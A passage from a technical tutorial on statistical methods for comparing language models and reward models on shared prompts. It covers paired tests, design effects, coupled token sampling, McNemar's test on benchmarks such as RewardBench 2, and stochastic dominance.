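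When models are compared, each prompt acts as a block, meaning a group that includes every treatment (here, every model). A prompt that makes one model likely to name someone tends to do the same to the others, and this shared effect cancels out in the difference. Grok 4.5 named someone in 38.0% of its responses and Perplexity Sonar Pro in 34.0%. Treating the responses as independent gives a difference of about 1.4 standard errors. Applying the design effect of 5.90 would reduce this to about 0.6. The study's own test, which compared the models within each prompt, gave 1.80, so the design effect moves the result in the wrong direction.

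The study also tested all four models together by shuffling the outcomes within each prompt 20,000 times. The differences were far larger than chance would produce (p < 0.0001), with Gemini 3.6 Flash lowest at 9.3%. But this test's null hypothesis is that the models behave identically on every prompt. If two models had the same average but differed on individual prompts, the test would reject too often as a test of equal averages. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new prompts should average the outcomes of each model's five responses to each prompt, take the difference between two models, and apply a paired test to the 120 differences. This test includes the paired prompt variance, which the shuffle leaves out.

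### Grouped questions in a paired comparison

If several prompts belong to one group, the differences between the two models' scores on those prompts may be correlated. Miller's clustered formula still works if the evaluator replaces each score with the difference. The relevant intraclass correlation is then that of the differences, which can be close to zero even if the scores themselves are strongly correlated, because a difficult passage that lowers both models' scores equally doesn't change the difference.

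Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured this correlation for ten leading models on a public leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. For each pair of neighbours in the ranking, he calculated how many questions a paired test would need to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power, and called the pair unresolved if the benchmark had fewer. Four of the nine pairs were unresolved when he treated the questions as independent, and six when he grouped them by subject.

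The median intraclass correlation of the differences was 0.001. For the models ranked fourth and fifth it was 0.036, because the gap between them came mainly from certain subjects. With an average of 859 questions per subject, even this small correlation gave a design effect of 31.5, which raised the required number of questions from 432 to 13,621.

An unresolved difference can still be significant. A pair counts as resolved if the observed gap is at least 2.8 standard errors, while significance at the 0.05 level takes only 1.96. The gap between the fourth and fifth models was 6.6 percentage points, which is about 15 standard errors, based on Kotawala's figures, if the questions are independent. It is about 2.6 if they are grouped by subject, which leaves it unresolved but still significant. The same grouping reduces the 1.9-point gap between the fifth and sixth models from about 4.0 to 1.6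 standard errors, so it is no longer significant.

Whether to group by subject depends on which subjects the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about. An evaluator who cares only about these 14 can treat them as fixed, so the choice of subjects adds no variance. An evaluator who wants to know how the models would do in other subjects has only 14 independent units and must also assume that they are representative.

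Kotawala also tried other groupings. Random groups brought the number of unresolved pairs back to four, as expected. Splitting each subject in half left five unresolved, and grouping questions by difficulty left all nine unresolved. The last result is less convincing, because he measured difficulty by the same ten models' scores and the benchmark was not built by drawing difficulty levels at random.

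Kotawala made 40 comparisons between five small models on four benchmarks from an older leaderboard, where the questions are independent. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53 between paired scores. This agrees well with Wang's finding that pairing roughly halves the variance.

A standard power calculator can lead to a plan with only half the questions such a comparison needs. Suppose two models have accuracies of 65% and 60% and their scores have a correlation of 0.3. The comparison then needs 1,028 shared questions. Kotawala reports that several common formulas and calculators give 736, and multiplying this by 1 − 0.3 to account for the correlation gives 515. The figure of 736 is based on the variance of one model's score, whereas a difference involves the variances of both. Two separate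 samples would need about 1,470 questions per model, and multiplying that number by 0.7 gives about 1,030.

### Three or more policies

Most leaderboards and training experiments compare more than two models. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes a collection of evaluations that supports paired and unpaired comparisons of two models, but calls comparisons of more than two statistically challenging. One problem is the number of pairs, K(K − 1)/2 for K models. Four models form 6 pairs and ten form 45, and every test is another chance of a false positive.

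Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 0.05 level produced at least one false positive in 19% of the simulations. The rate would be 26% if the tests were independent, but tests that share a model are correlated. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, lowered the rate to 4%.

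His alternative is to begin with one test of whether the models differ at all. He writes each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + effect of the model + effect of the question + remainder

The question effect is the same for every model, so it represents shared difficulty. The test, a repeated-measures analysis of variance, compares the variation between the models' averages with the variation in the remainders. For two models it is equivalent to the paired t-test. If the result is significant, the evaluator then compares individual pairs of models, correcting for the number of pairs.

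Mandujano Reyes applied this to six models of about 7 billion parameters, using 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. The test statistic was 4.45 (p = 0.0005) with the question effect and 2.90 (p = 0.013) without it. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly at the 0.05 level in uncorrected paired tests, and three still did after a Bonferroni correction.

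He first fitted a statistical model with an effect for each subject but none for individual questions. It gave a standard error of 1.57 percentage points for the difference between two evaluated models, barely smaller than an unpaired analysis gives. Adding an effect for each question reduced the standard error to 1.30 points, because only this effect accounts for both evaluated models answering the same questions.

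The combined model gives every pair of language models the same standard error, although the separate paired tests gave values from 1.13 to 1.40 points. The smallest value was for Yi-6B and Yi-6B-Chat, two versions of one model that presumably tend to succeed on the same questions. The combined model also put one comparison just short of significance (p = 0.0034, with a cutoff of 0.0033) that was significant after correction in the paired tests.

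The other limitation arises when questions are grouped by subject. The subject effect is the same for all language models, so it cancels out of every difference between them. The statistical model therefore assumes that the gap between two language models doesn't depend on the subject, and this assumption failed for Kotawala's fourth and fifth models. To generalise to new subjects, an evaluator would have to add an effect for each combination of language model and subject.

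### Sharing the sampling randomness

Everything so far assumes that the policies sample responses independently. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), the models use the same random numbers as well as the same prompts. The part of the covariance that was zero, E[Cov(A, B | X)], can then be positive, which reduces the variance of the difference between the policies' rewards.

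To sample a token, the method draws a random number from a Gumbel distribution for every possible next token and adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability. It then picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the policy gives it. If two policies use the same random numbers and have similar probabilities, they will usually pick the same token.

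Suppose the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes". Policy A gives this answer with probability 0.6 and policy B with probability 0.7. With independent sampling, the variance of the difference in their scores on this question is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45. With shared random numbers, B says "yes" whenever A does, so both are right 60% of the time, only B is right 10%, and both are wrong 30%. The covariance of their scores is 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.18, and the variance of the difference falls to 0.45 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.09.

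Each policy still gives every response with its usual probability, so its expected reward doesn't change and neither does the expected difference. The random numbers must be new for each prompt, because reusing them would make the pairs dependent, which is the seed problem described for the HC-RLHF safety test.

Compared with independent sampling on shared prompts, coupling reduces the variance of the difference by 2 · E[Cov(A, B | X)]. Corvelo Benz and colleagues use the full covariance, Cov(A, B), in their formula for this reduction. That overstates the gain, because the full covariance includes covariance due to prompt difficulty, which already reduces the variance under independent sampling on shared prompts. Their experiments avoid this problem by measuring the covariance separately for each question.

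Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that coupling reduces the variance when a question has two possible one-token answers, and when it has more if the models are similar enough. In one experiment, Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions on computer science. With coupling, 40% fewer samples were enough to estimate the difference in accuracy equally well. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models, such as a model and its quantized version, but was almost zero for very different models. Coupling probably helps less for long responses, because once the two responses differ by a word, the models are continuing different texts.

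#### Win rates can change

Coupling changes the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which one policy's response beats the other's, but not the difference in average reward. In the yes-or-no example, independent sampling gives A a win rate of 18% and B a win rate of 28%. With coupling, A never wins and B wins 10% of the time. In both cases B leads by 10 percentage points and the remaining prompts are ties.

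With three or more models, this can change the ranking. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two questions and three models:

| Model | Chance of the preferred answer, question 1 | Chance of the preferred answer, question 2 | Average win rate, independent | Average win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

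Model 3 has the highest win rate with independent sampling, while model 1 has the highest with coupling. Model 1 gives the preferred answer most often, 70% of the time on average compared with 69% and 69.5%, so in this case the coupled ranking agrees with the ranking by average score.

The effect also appeared when GPT-4o judged the responses of six Llama models to 500 user questions. With independent sampling, the 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit version tied for first, with win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With coupling, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original model alone came first. But the published 95% intervals extend only 0.2 points to either side. Intervals that narrow would account for variation between the 500 questions only if win rates differed implausibly little from one question to the next, by about 2 points. The original model's lead under coupling may therefore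 not hold on new questions.

#### When coupling is practical

Coupling requires control over the sampling and models that share a token vocabulary. It therefore suits a developer comparing versions of one model better than an outsider comparing two commercial APIs. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest converting models with different vocabularies to work character by character, but this involves approximations that could change the models' relative performance.

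The paired test remains valid with coupled responses because the pairs for different prompts are still independent. With several coupled pairs per prompt, the evaluator can average their differences within each prompt before applying the test. Neither coupling nor averaging more responses can reduce the paired prompt variance, so a developer whose models differ mainly in which prompts they handle well still needs more prompts.

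## Two reward models scoring the same responses

Coupled sampling creates extra covariance because two policies use the same random numbers. When two reward models score the same batch, they share the prompt and the whole response, so their scores are often correlated even more strongly. Researchers normally compare reward models this way, since they have no reason to generate new responses for each one.

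Two benchmarks are examples of such data. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part of PPE has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, all for tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems and coding exercises. For each prompt, one of four language models generated all 32 responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them with one right and three wrong responses.

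### Independent pairs, dependent lists

Suppose that reward models r_A and r_B each score one response to each of n prompts. As in the HC-RLHF proof, the response is Y = g(X, U), where U stands for the policy's random numbers. The two scores of response i are

(A_i, B_i) = (r_A(X_i, Y_i), r_B(X_i, Y_i)) = F(X_i, U_i)

F is still the same function for every prompt, and it now outputs a pair of numbers. If the (X_i, U_i) are i.i.d., then so are the pairs (A_i, B_i), and so are the A_i alone and the B_i alone. But A_i and B_i depend on the same prompt and the same random numbers, so model A's third score may contain a lot of information about model B's third score, though it contains none about model B's fourth.

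An evaluator could create this design from PPE by picking one of the 32 responses to each prompt at random. Frick and colleagues removed most prompts on which the language model got fewer than 10% or more than 90% of its responses right. This filter changes the population to questions that the language model sometimes answers correctly, but it doesn't make the remaining prompts depend on each other, because they applied it to each prompt separately.

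### The covariance from sharing a response

With μ_A(X) and μ_B(X) now standing for the two reward models' mean scores on a prompt, the covariance has the same two parts as for two policies:

Cov(A, B) = Cov(μ_A(X), μ_B(X)) + E[Cov(A, B | X)]

The first term again comes from prompt difficulty. The second term, which was zero for policies that sample independently, is usually nonzero here because both reward models score the same response. If a response is unusually good for its prompt, both scores tend to be high.

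In the cooking example, suppose reward model A gives the scores used so far. Reward model B agrees with A on three questions but gives a higher score to the other answer about fish stew.

| Prompt | A's scores for the two answers | B's scores for the same answers | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg? | 10, 6 | 10, 6 | 0, 0 |
| What can replace butter in a cake? | 8, 4 | 8, 4 | 0, 0 |
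| Why did my bread not rise? | 6, 2 | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Can I refreeze a fish stew? | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 4, −4 |

Both models' scores have a mean of 5 and a variance of 9. Their prompt-level means are identical, so the first term is the variance of those means, 5. The covariance given the prompt is 4 on three questions and −4 on the fourth, which averages to 2. The total covariance is therefore 7, and the correlation is 7/9, about 0.78.

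| What the two reward models score | Covariance | Variance of A − B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to separate prompts | 0 | 18 |
| Separate responses to the same prompts | 5 | 8 |
| The same responses | 7 | 4 |

The second term can also be negative. A detailed answer to a dangerous question may score high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness, while a refusal does the opposite. If the second model scores harm instead of harmlessness, as a cost model does, the sign reverses.

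A strong positive correlation is more likely when the two models are meant to measure the same thing. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models acting as judges with Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of verdicts without writing any text. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% that independent errors would produce. Rao and Callison-Burch had expected such different designs to make different mistakes. The 96.0% figure doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the response, since all the judges saw both.

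### How often the two-sample test rejects

Suppose that both scores have the same variance σ² and that their correlation is ρ. (In this section, ρ is the correlation between the two scores of one response, not the intraclass correlation.) The two-sample test calculates

z = (Ā − B̄) / √(2σ²/n)

The denominator would be correct if the lists were independent. The actual variance of Ā − B̄ is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, so if the two expected scores are equal, z has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ) instead of 1. The test rejects when z is beyond ±1.96, which happens with probability

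false positive rate = 2Φ(−1.96/√(1 − ρ))

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

| Correlation between the scores | Standard deviation of z | False positive rate at the 0.05 level |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.22 | 11% |
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.001% |

If the variances differ, the same formula applies with ρ replaced by 2ρσ_Aσ_B/(σ_A² + σ_B²), which makes the error smaller. For example, when one model's scores have five times the standard deviation of the other's, a correlation of 0.8 has the same effect as one of about 0.31, and the false positive rate is about 2%.

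Overestimating the standard error pushes the false positive rate far below 5%, and it also reduces the test's power. Suppose the two models score 400 responses, both scores have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8 and the true difference in means is 0.1. The two-sample test uses a standard error of √(2/400), or 0.071, so it rejects only if the observed difference is at least 0.139. The observed difference actually varies around 0.1 with a standard deviation of √(0.4/400), or 0.032, so it reaches 0.139 about 11% of the time. The paired test uses 0.032 as its standard error, rejects from 0.062 upwards, and detects the difference about 89% of the time.

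If each reward model scored separate responses to separate prompts, the two-sample test would be valid and have about 29% power. An evaluator who shares the responses but ignores the pairing therefore has less power than one who doesn't share them. The two-sample test would need about 1,250 shared responses, instead of 400, to match the paired test's 89% power. The loss is large only when the true difference is small. With a true difference of 0.2, the two-sample test on 400 shared responses would detect it about 97% of the time.

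A reader who knows the correlation ρ can correct a published z by dividing it by √(1 − ρ), provided the variances are about equal. With ρ = 0.8, a z of 1.41 becomes 3.16, and the p-value falls from 0.16 to 0.002.

### Results that remain valid

The dependence between the lists doesn't affect a confidence interval for one reward model's average, because each list is i.i.d. The difference between the averages is also still an unbiased estimate, because the expected value of a difference is the difference of the expected values, whether or not the variables are independent. Treating the lists as independent only makes the standard error of the difference wrong.

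The probability that at least one of two errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. This union bound holds whatever the correlation between the errors, so it can be used for statements about both scores at once. Suppose a developer calculates a 97.5% confidence interval for average helpfulness and another for average harm from the same responses. Each interval misses its true value with probability at most 2.5%, so both contain their true values with probability at least 95%. Assuming independence would raise this only to 95.06%.

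A developer who releases a policy only if it passes two safety tests can use the full error probability δ for each test instead of dividing it between them. If the policy violates the first limit, the developer releases it only if the first test wrongly passes it, which has a probability of at most δ. The same holds for the second limit, so the probability of releasing a policy that violates either limit is at most δ.

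### Scores in different units

The paired test gives a correct p-value for the hypothesis that two reward models have the same average score. But that hypothesis may be meaningless, because reward models don't share a unit.

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses with the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that people prefer response y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1/(1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

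This formula depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding the same prompt-dependent constant to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged. If r(x, y) fits the human choices, r(x, y) + c(x) fits them equally well for any function c, but the average reward changes by E[c(X)], which can be any number. A reward model that averages 3 on a batch may therefore predict exactly the same preferences as one that averages −2.

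These offsets also affect the variance of the difference between two reward models' scores, because that difference includes c_A(X) − c_B(X). This term varies from prompt to prompt for reasons unrelated to the responses, so the estimated difference and its standard error both partly reflect arbitrary results of training.

Some training methods limit the offset, but only by convention. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests one objective that penalises the square of the batch's average reward. This pulls the average towards zero, so two models trained with it may have similar averages because of the penalty alone. Comparisons between responses to different prompts, by contrast, would provide evidence about c(x). *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory does not require the compared responses to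 share a prompt. With enough comparisons across prompts, only one constant for the whole reward model would remain undetermined.

The scale is less arbitrary, because the formula turns a reward difference of 1 into a preference probability of 73%. In practice it still varies with the training method. Lin and colleagues trained reward models on soft targets, which set the probability that people prefer one response to, say, 95% instead of 100%. The average gap between two responses' rewards was 78% to 93% of the gap for a model trained on ordinary labels, depending on the objective and on which pairs received which target. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point. The scale also varies with the random seed, as two models with the same training method and data had average gaps of 1.45 and 1.57 and accuracies of 74.3% and 74.9%.

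Standardising each model's scores within the batch doesn't solve this, because it makes both averages exactly zero. A paired t-test then always gives t = 0, whatever the reward models or responses. Standardising also makes the variances equal, so a test of whole distributions can detect only differences in shape.

Comparing responses to the same prompt avoids the offset. To measure how well a reward model separates right from wrong responses, Frick and colleagues rescale its 32 scores for each prompt so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. This removes the offset and the scale. It also stretches trivial differences, because scores that barely distinguish the 32 responses end up with the same range as scores that separate them clearly.

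Another solution is to compare policies within each reward model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) divides the improvement from training against one reward model by the improvement from training directly against the reference reward model. Each improvement is a difference in scores from the reference model on the same prompts, so the model's offset cancels in the subtraction and its scale cancels in the division.

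### McNemar's test for accuracy

Most reward model benchmarks report accuracy instead of average reward. Each prompt has two responses, one of which should score higher, and accuracy is the fraction of prompts on which it does. Adding a constant to all scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change which response scores higher, so accuracies are comparable between reward models. The results are still paired, because every reward model scores the same responses.

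Suppose two reward models judge 1,000 pairs, with these invented results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 730 | 70 |
| **A wrong** | 40 | 160 |

A is 80% accurate and B is 77% accurate. The two-sample test estimates the standard error of the difference as √((0.8 × 0.2 + 0.77 × 0.23)/1000), or 1.84 percentage points. This gives z = 3/1.84 = 1.63 and a p-value of about 0.10.

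McNemar's test uses only the 110 pairs on which exactly one model is right. On the other 890, the difference between the models is zero, whether both are right or both wrong. If the models are equally accurate, each of the 110 is equally likely to favour either, like the toss of a fair coin. The expected number for A is 55, with a standard deviation of √110/2, or 5.24. The observed 70 is 15 higher, so

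z = (70 − 40)/√(70 + 40) = 2.86

The p-value is about 0.004. The two results differ because the two models' right answers are correlated, at about 0.68 in this table. Dividing 1.63 by √(1 − 0.68) gives nearly the same z as McNemar's test.

Published versions of the test differ slightly. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in language model responses, subtracts 1 from the difference between the two counts to allow for counts being whole numbers. In the example, this raises the p-value to about 0.006. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026), which compares ways for language models to exchange information, calculates the exact binomial probability because some of its counts are small. It uses a one-sided test, which roughly halves the p-value and is justified only if the researchers chose the direction before seeing the results.

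Significance depends on the number of disagreements as well as the gap in accuracy. If A and B had disagreed on 400 pairs, split 215 to 185, A would still be 3 points ahead, but z would be only 1.5. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of language models as evaluators, estimates that a comparison on 400 judgments needs roughly 40 to 50 disagreements to reach significance with 80% power. That figure has to assume a particular split, because with 45 disagreements and a continuity correction, a 30 to 15 split would be significant but 29 to 16 would not.

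### The top of RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues count a reward model as right on a prompt only if it gives the right response the highest of four scores, so guessing has an accuracy of 25%. McNemar's test works the same way with four responses as with two. The "ties" domain is an exception. Its questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several right answers, and a model's result also depends on whether the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers exceeds the spread of its scores for the right ones.

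The published overall score is an unweighted average of six domains, whose sizes range from 102 to 495 prompts. An evaluator should therefore compute the paired difference and its variance in each domain, then combine them with equal weights. Pooling all the prompts in one McNemar test would not test the difference in overall score, because it would give the largest domain nearly five times the weight of the smallest.

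The top six models scored between 75.8 and 77.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to act as a judge, came first with 77.2, and QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a conventional reward model, came second with 76.7. Each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, calculated from the accuracies and domain sizes with the ties score treated as right-or-wrong. If two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of their difference is also about 1.1, so a gap has to reach about 2.2 points to be significant. Gemini's lead over each of the next seven models is smaller than that. Malik and colleagues tried two prompting methods for each language model and reported the better result, which gives these models a slight advantage.

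The two models differ much more clearly on individual domains than on average. Gemini scored 55.3% on following precise instructions and QRM scored 37.2%. On the "focus" domain, which tests whether a response stays on topic, Gemini scored 86.7% and QRM 95.4%. These gaps are about 3.3 and 4.8 standard errors even in a two-sample test, so we can conclude that the models differ on both domains without knowing the correlation. A developer choosing between the two would learn more from the domain scores than from the half-point gap in the average.

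Pairing helps most for closely related models. Two versions of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 75.8 and 75.3 overall. They probably succeed on many of the same prompts, so their paired standard error could be well below 1.1 points. Readers can't calculate it from the two accuracies alone, but they could if each model's result on every prompt were published.

### Separate intervals in Personalized RewardBench

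*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can identify the response a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains two otherwise good responses, one that meets the user's criteria and one that avoids them. The best model tested reached 75.9% in one of the three subject areas.

Ma and colleagues calculated a 95% Wilson interval for the accuracy of each of six conventional reward models in each area. The intervals extend about 3 points to either side, and the researchers conclude that the rankings are statistically robust. Each interval is valid for one model's accuracy, but the models judged the same pairs, and separate intervals don't directly show whether one model is better than another.

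Even taken at face value, the intervals don't support the conclusion, because they leave most of the ranking open. Six models in three areas make 45 comparisons, and the two intervals don't overlap in only 18 of them. Those 18 include all 15 comparisons with InternLM2-1.8B, which came last in every area. In the other three, InternLM2-7B beat three different models on questions about society and culture.

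Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. On lifestyle questions, InternLM2-7B scored 71.8% (interval 69.0% to 74.5%) and InternLM2-20B scored 67.6% (64.6% to 70.4%). The intervals overlap slightly, but the difference is about 2.0 standard errors in a two-sample test, and about 2.9 in a paired test if the models' results have a correlation of 0.5. Some ranks would remain uncertain at any realistic correlation. For example, the 1.4-point gap between two small Skywork models on arts questions would be significant only if the correlation were above about 0.9.

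Ma and colleagues wanted to show that their benchmark predicts which reward models produce better policies, so they compared the accuracy ranking of six reward models with the ranking of the resulting policies. The rank correlation was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses and 0.37 when it was used to train the policy. Two random orderings of six models would have a correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Testing on thousands of pairs makes each model's accuracy more precise, but the correlation is still computed from only six models.

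In the same work, Ma and colleagues also checked the effect of paraphrasing. They rewrote all the responses, measured the accuracies again and found changes of at most 2.1 points, which they call statistically flat because they are smaller than the intervals' 3-point half-widths. This is a riskier use of the intervals, because a test that rejects too rarely favours their conclusion. The same reward model judged both versions of each pair, so the two results are correlated. The changes are also averages over all three areas, so they have smaller standard errors than a result from one area. If the check used all 2,830 pairs, the largest change, a fall from 65.8% to 63.7%, would be significant at the 0.05 level as long as the correlation was above about 0.3.

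Rao and Callison-Burch avoid this by requiring positive evidence that two judges are similar. They call two judges different if the 95% interval for the paired difference excludes zero, and equivalent if the 90% interval lies within 5 points of zero. They call any other result inconclusive. Of Jev's 27 comparisons with language models, 8 showed a difference, 8 showed equivalence and 11 were inconclusive. They chose the 5-point margin after seeing the data, which weakens the equivalence results.

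### Reward Auditor's paired tests

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model becomes less certain about preferences when, for example, the prompt contains typos or the responses are formatted differently. It treats the scores before and after the change as paired. The scores all come from one reward model, but the statistics are the same as when two reward models score one set of responses.

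For each preference pair, they use the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the reward model's confidence in the preferred response, M, and its confidence after the change, M′. From the differences ΔM = M − M′ they calculate the usual paired t statistic and an effect size, Cohen's d:

d = mean(ΔM) / sd(ΔM)

Unlike t, d doesn't grow with the number of pairs. The p-value comes from repeatedly giving each difference a random sign and recalculating t, which is equivalent to swapping M and M′ within randomly chosen pairs.

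Random signs are strictly justified only if positive and negative differences of the same size are equally likely when the change has no effect. This assumption is stronger than an average of zero, and it could fail if a change slightly raised confidence in most pairs and sharply reduced it in a few. Even then, dividing by the standard deviation makes the test approximately valid when there are many pairs.

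Zang and colleagues audit ten kinds of change, so they also adjust the p-values with a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

Their decision rule is harder to interpret because it doesn't match their definition of suitability. They define a reward model as suitable if its average confidence falls by no more than a margin m, but the rule compares m with Cohen's d. A fall of 1 percentage point with a standard deviation of 1 point gives d = 1, while a fall of 10 points with a standard deviation of 40 gives d = 0.25, so the rule would treat the smaller fall as four times as serious. A confidence interval for the average fall could be compared directly with m.

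Using confidence removes the prompt-dependent offset, because the formula subtracts two rewards for the same prompt, but confidence still depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward moves confidences closer to 0 or 1. An evaluator who compares the confidences of two reward models would therefore partly measure the difference in their scales.

### Resampling prompts jointly

Lin and colleagues compared reward models from five training objectives on 22,561 preference pairs from 12,554 distinct prompts. To calculate intervals, they resampled whole prompts 50,000 times. In each draw, every reward model gets the same prompts, including any repeats.

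Each draw uses the same prompts for both models, so the difference between their accuracies varies across draws only as much as a paired difference should. A draw with many easy prompts raises both accuracies, and the increase largely cancels in the difference. If each model had a separate draw of prompts, the increase wouldn't cancel, and the intervals would be too wide whenever the models' results were positively correlated.

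To account for scale, they divided each model's reward gaps by the average gap of a reference model trained with the same objective and seed on ordinary labels. For the standard Bradley–Terry objective, one way of assigning soft targets preserved 90% of the reference gap and another preserved 82%, with an interval of 6.7 to 9.3 percentage points for the difference.

Joint resampling also helped show that accuracies were similar. For all fifteen combinations of objective and soft targets, the interval for the change in accuracy stayed within 1 percentage point of zero. Separate draws would have widened these intervals, and some might have extended beyond 1 point.

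Lin and colleagues also resample the training seeds, because they want to compare training methods and not just particular reward models. They used only three seeds per method, so their estimate of the uncertainty from seeds is poor. Someone choosing between two finished reward models can treat the seeds as fixed and resample only the prompts.

### Thirty-two responses per prompt

With all 32 responses to each PPE prompt, the pairs of scores are no longer i.i.d., because those for the same prompt depend on each other. The evaluator has to account for both kinds of dependence and should begin with the pairing. For response j to prompt i, the difference is D_ij = A_ij − B_ij. Averaging D_ij over the 32 responses leaves one number per prompt, and a paired test can treat these averages as independent if the prompts are. Their variance is

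Var(μ_A(X) − μ_B(X)) + E[Var(A − B | X)]/32

As in *Who Gets Named*, the design effect of the separate lists is the wrong correction for a comparison. In the cooking example, each reward model's scores have an intraclass correlation of 5/9, so 32 responses per prompt would give a design effect of 1 + 31 × 5/9, or about 18. But the two models have the same mean on each prompt, so the differences between their scores have an intraclass correlation of zero and a design effect of 1. Using a design effect of 18 for the differences would make the standard error more than four times too large.

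The opposite can happen with real reward models. If their prompt-dependent offsets differ a lot, D_ij is nearly the same for all 32 responses to a prompt, and the intraclass correlation of the differences is close to 1. The 32 responses then provide little more information than one response would.

PPE's accuracy figures need the same treatment. Frick and colleagues drew five pairs from each prompt's 32 responses, each with one right and one wrong response, for a total of about 12,800 pairs. The top two models had average accuracies of 69% and 68%. Suppose, with invented figures, that the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5 and the differences between them have an intraclass correlation of 0.2 within prompts. A McNemar test on all the pairs would use a standard error of about 0.41 percentage points, so a one-point gap would be significant, with z = 2.4. The design effect is 1 +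 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, which raises the standard error to 0.55 and lowers z to 1.8. Averaging the five differences within each prompt, or resampling whole prompts, accounts for the correlation within prompts, including when two of the five pairs contain the same response.

Grouping the results by prompt may not be enough, because the same question can appear up to four times with responses from different language models. The total of 2,555 prompts is close to 2,560, which is 128 prompts for each of four language models on each of five source benchmarks. Frick and colleagues chose the questions separately for each language model, and used every question if a source had fewer than 500. If a reward model scores responses to one kind of maths problem wrongly, it may do so for all four language models, so the safest analysis groups the results by the original question.

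Using fewer prompts with more responses to each usually reduces precision, but Wen and colleagues found that, for the same total number of responses, tests with more responses per prompt better predicted how well a policy would perform after training on the reward model. They also found that policies trained on reward models with similar accuracy could perform quite differently. A significant McNemar test shows that one reward model ranks these responses more accurately, but a developer still has to check the policy trained on it.

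## Comparing whole reward distributions on shared prompts: stochastic dominance tests

McNemar's test and the paired t-test compare a single number per model. Two policies with the same average reward can differ in how often they give terrible responses, and this difference may matter more than the average if one bad answer can do serious harm. Evaluators who care about this compare the whole distribution of rewards, or its lower tail. Sharing prompts or responses creates dependence in these comparisons too, and the resulting error is harder to correct than for averages.

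### First- and second-order dominance

Suppose higher scores are better, and let F_A(t) be the probability that policy A scores t or lower. A has first-order stochastic dominance over B if

F_A(t) ≤ F_B(t) for every t

This means that every quantile of A's scores is at least as high as the same quantile of B's. The rival cooking assistant scores one point higher than the original on every question, so it dominates the original in this way. Anyone who prefers higher scores should choose it, whatever their attitude to risk.

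Second-order dominance compares the averages of each policy's worst scores. A dominates B if the average of A's worst 1% is at least as high as the average of B's worst 1%, and the same holds for the worst 2%, the worst 50% and every other share up to 100%. Statisticians call such an average the tail value at risk or conditional value at risk (CVaR). If A dominates B, anyone who is risk-averse should choose A. A's overall average is also at least as high as B's, because the worst 100% includes every score.

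Suppose a third, cautious assistant gives fewer brilliant answers and fewer bad ones. Each assistant has eight equally likely scores.

| Assistant | Scores | Worst eighth | Worst quarter | Worst half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, 8, 10 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Rival | 1, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7, 9, 11 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Cautious | 3, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 7, 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

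The cautious assistant has second-order but not first-order dominance over the original, because its best score is 7 instead of 10. Neither the cautious assistant nor the rival dominates the other, because the cautious assistant is better in the worst half and the rival has the higher average. A risk-averse developer could reasonably choose either.

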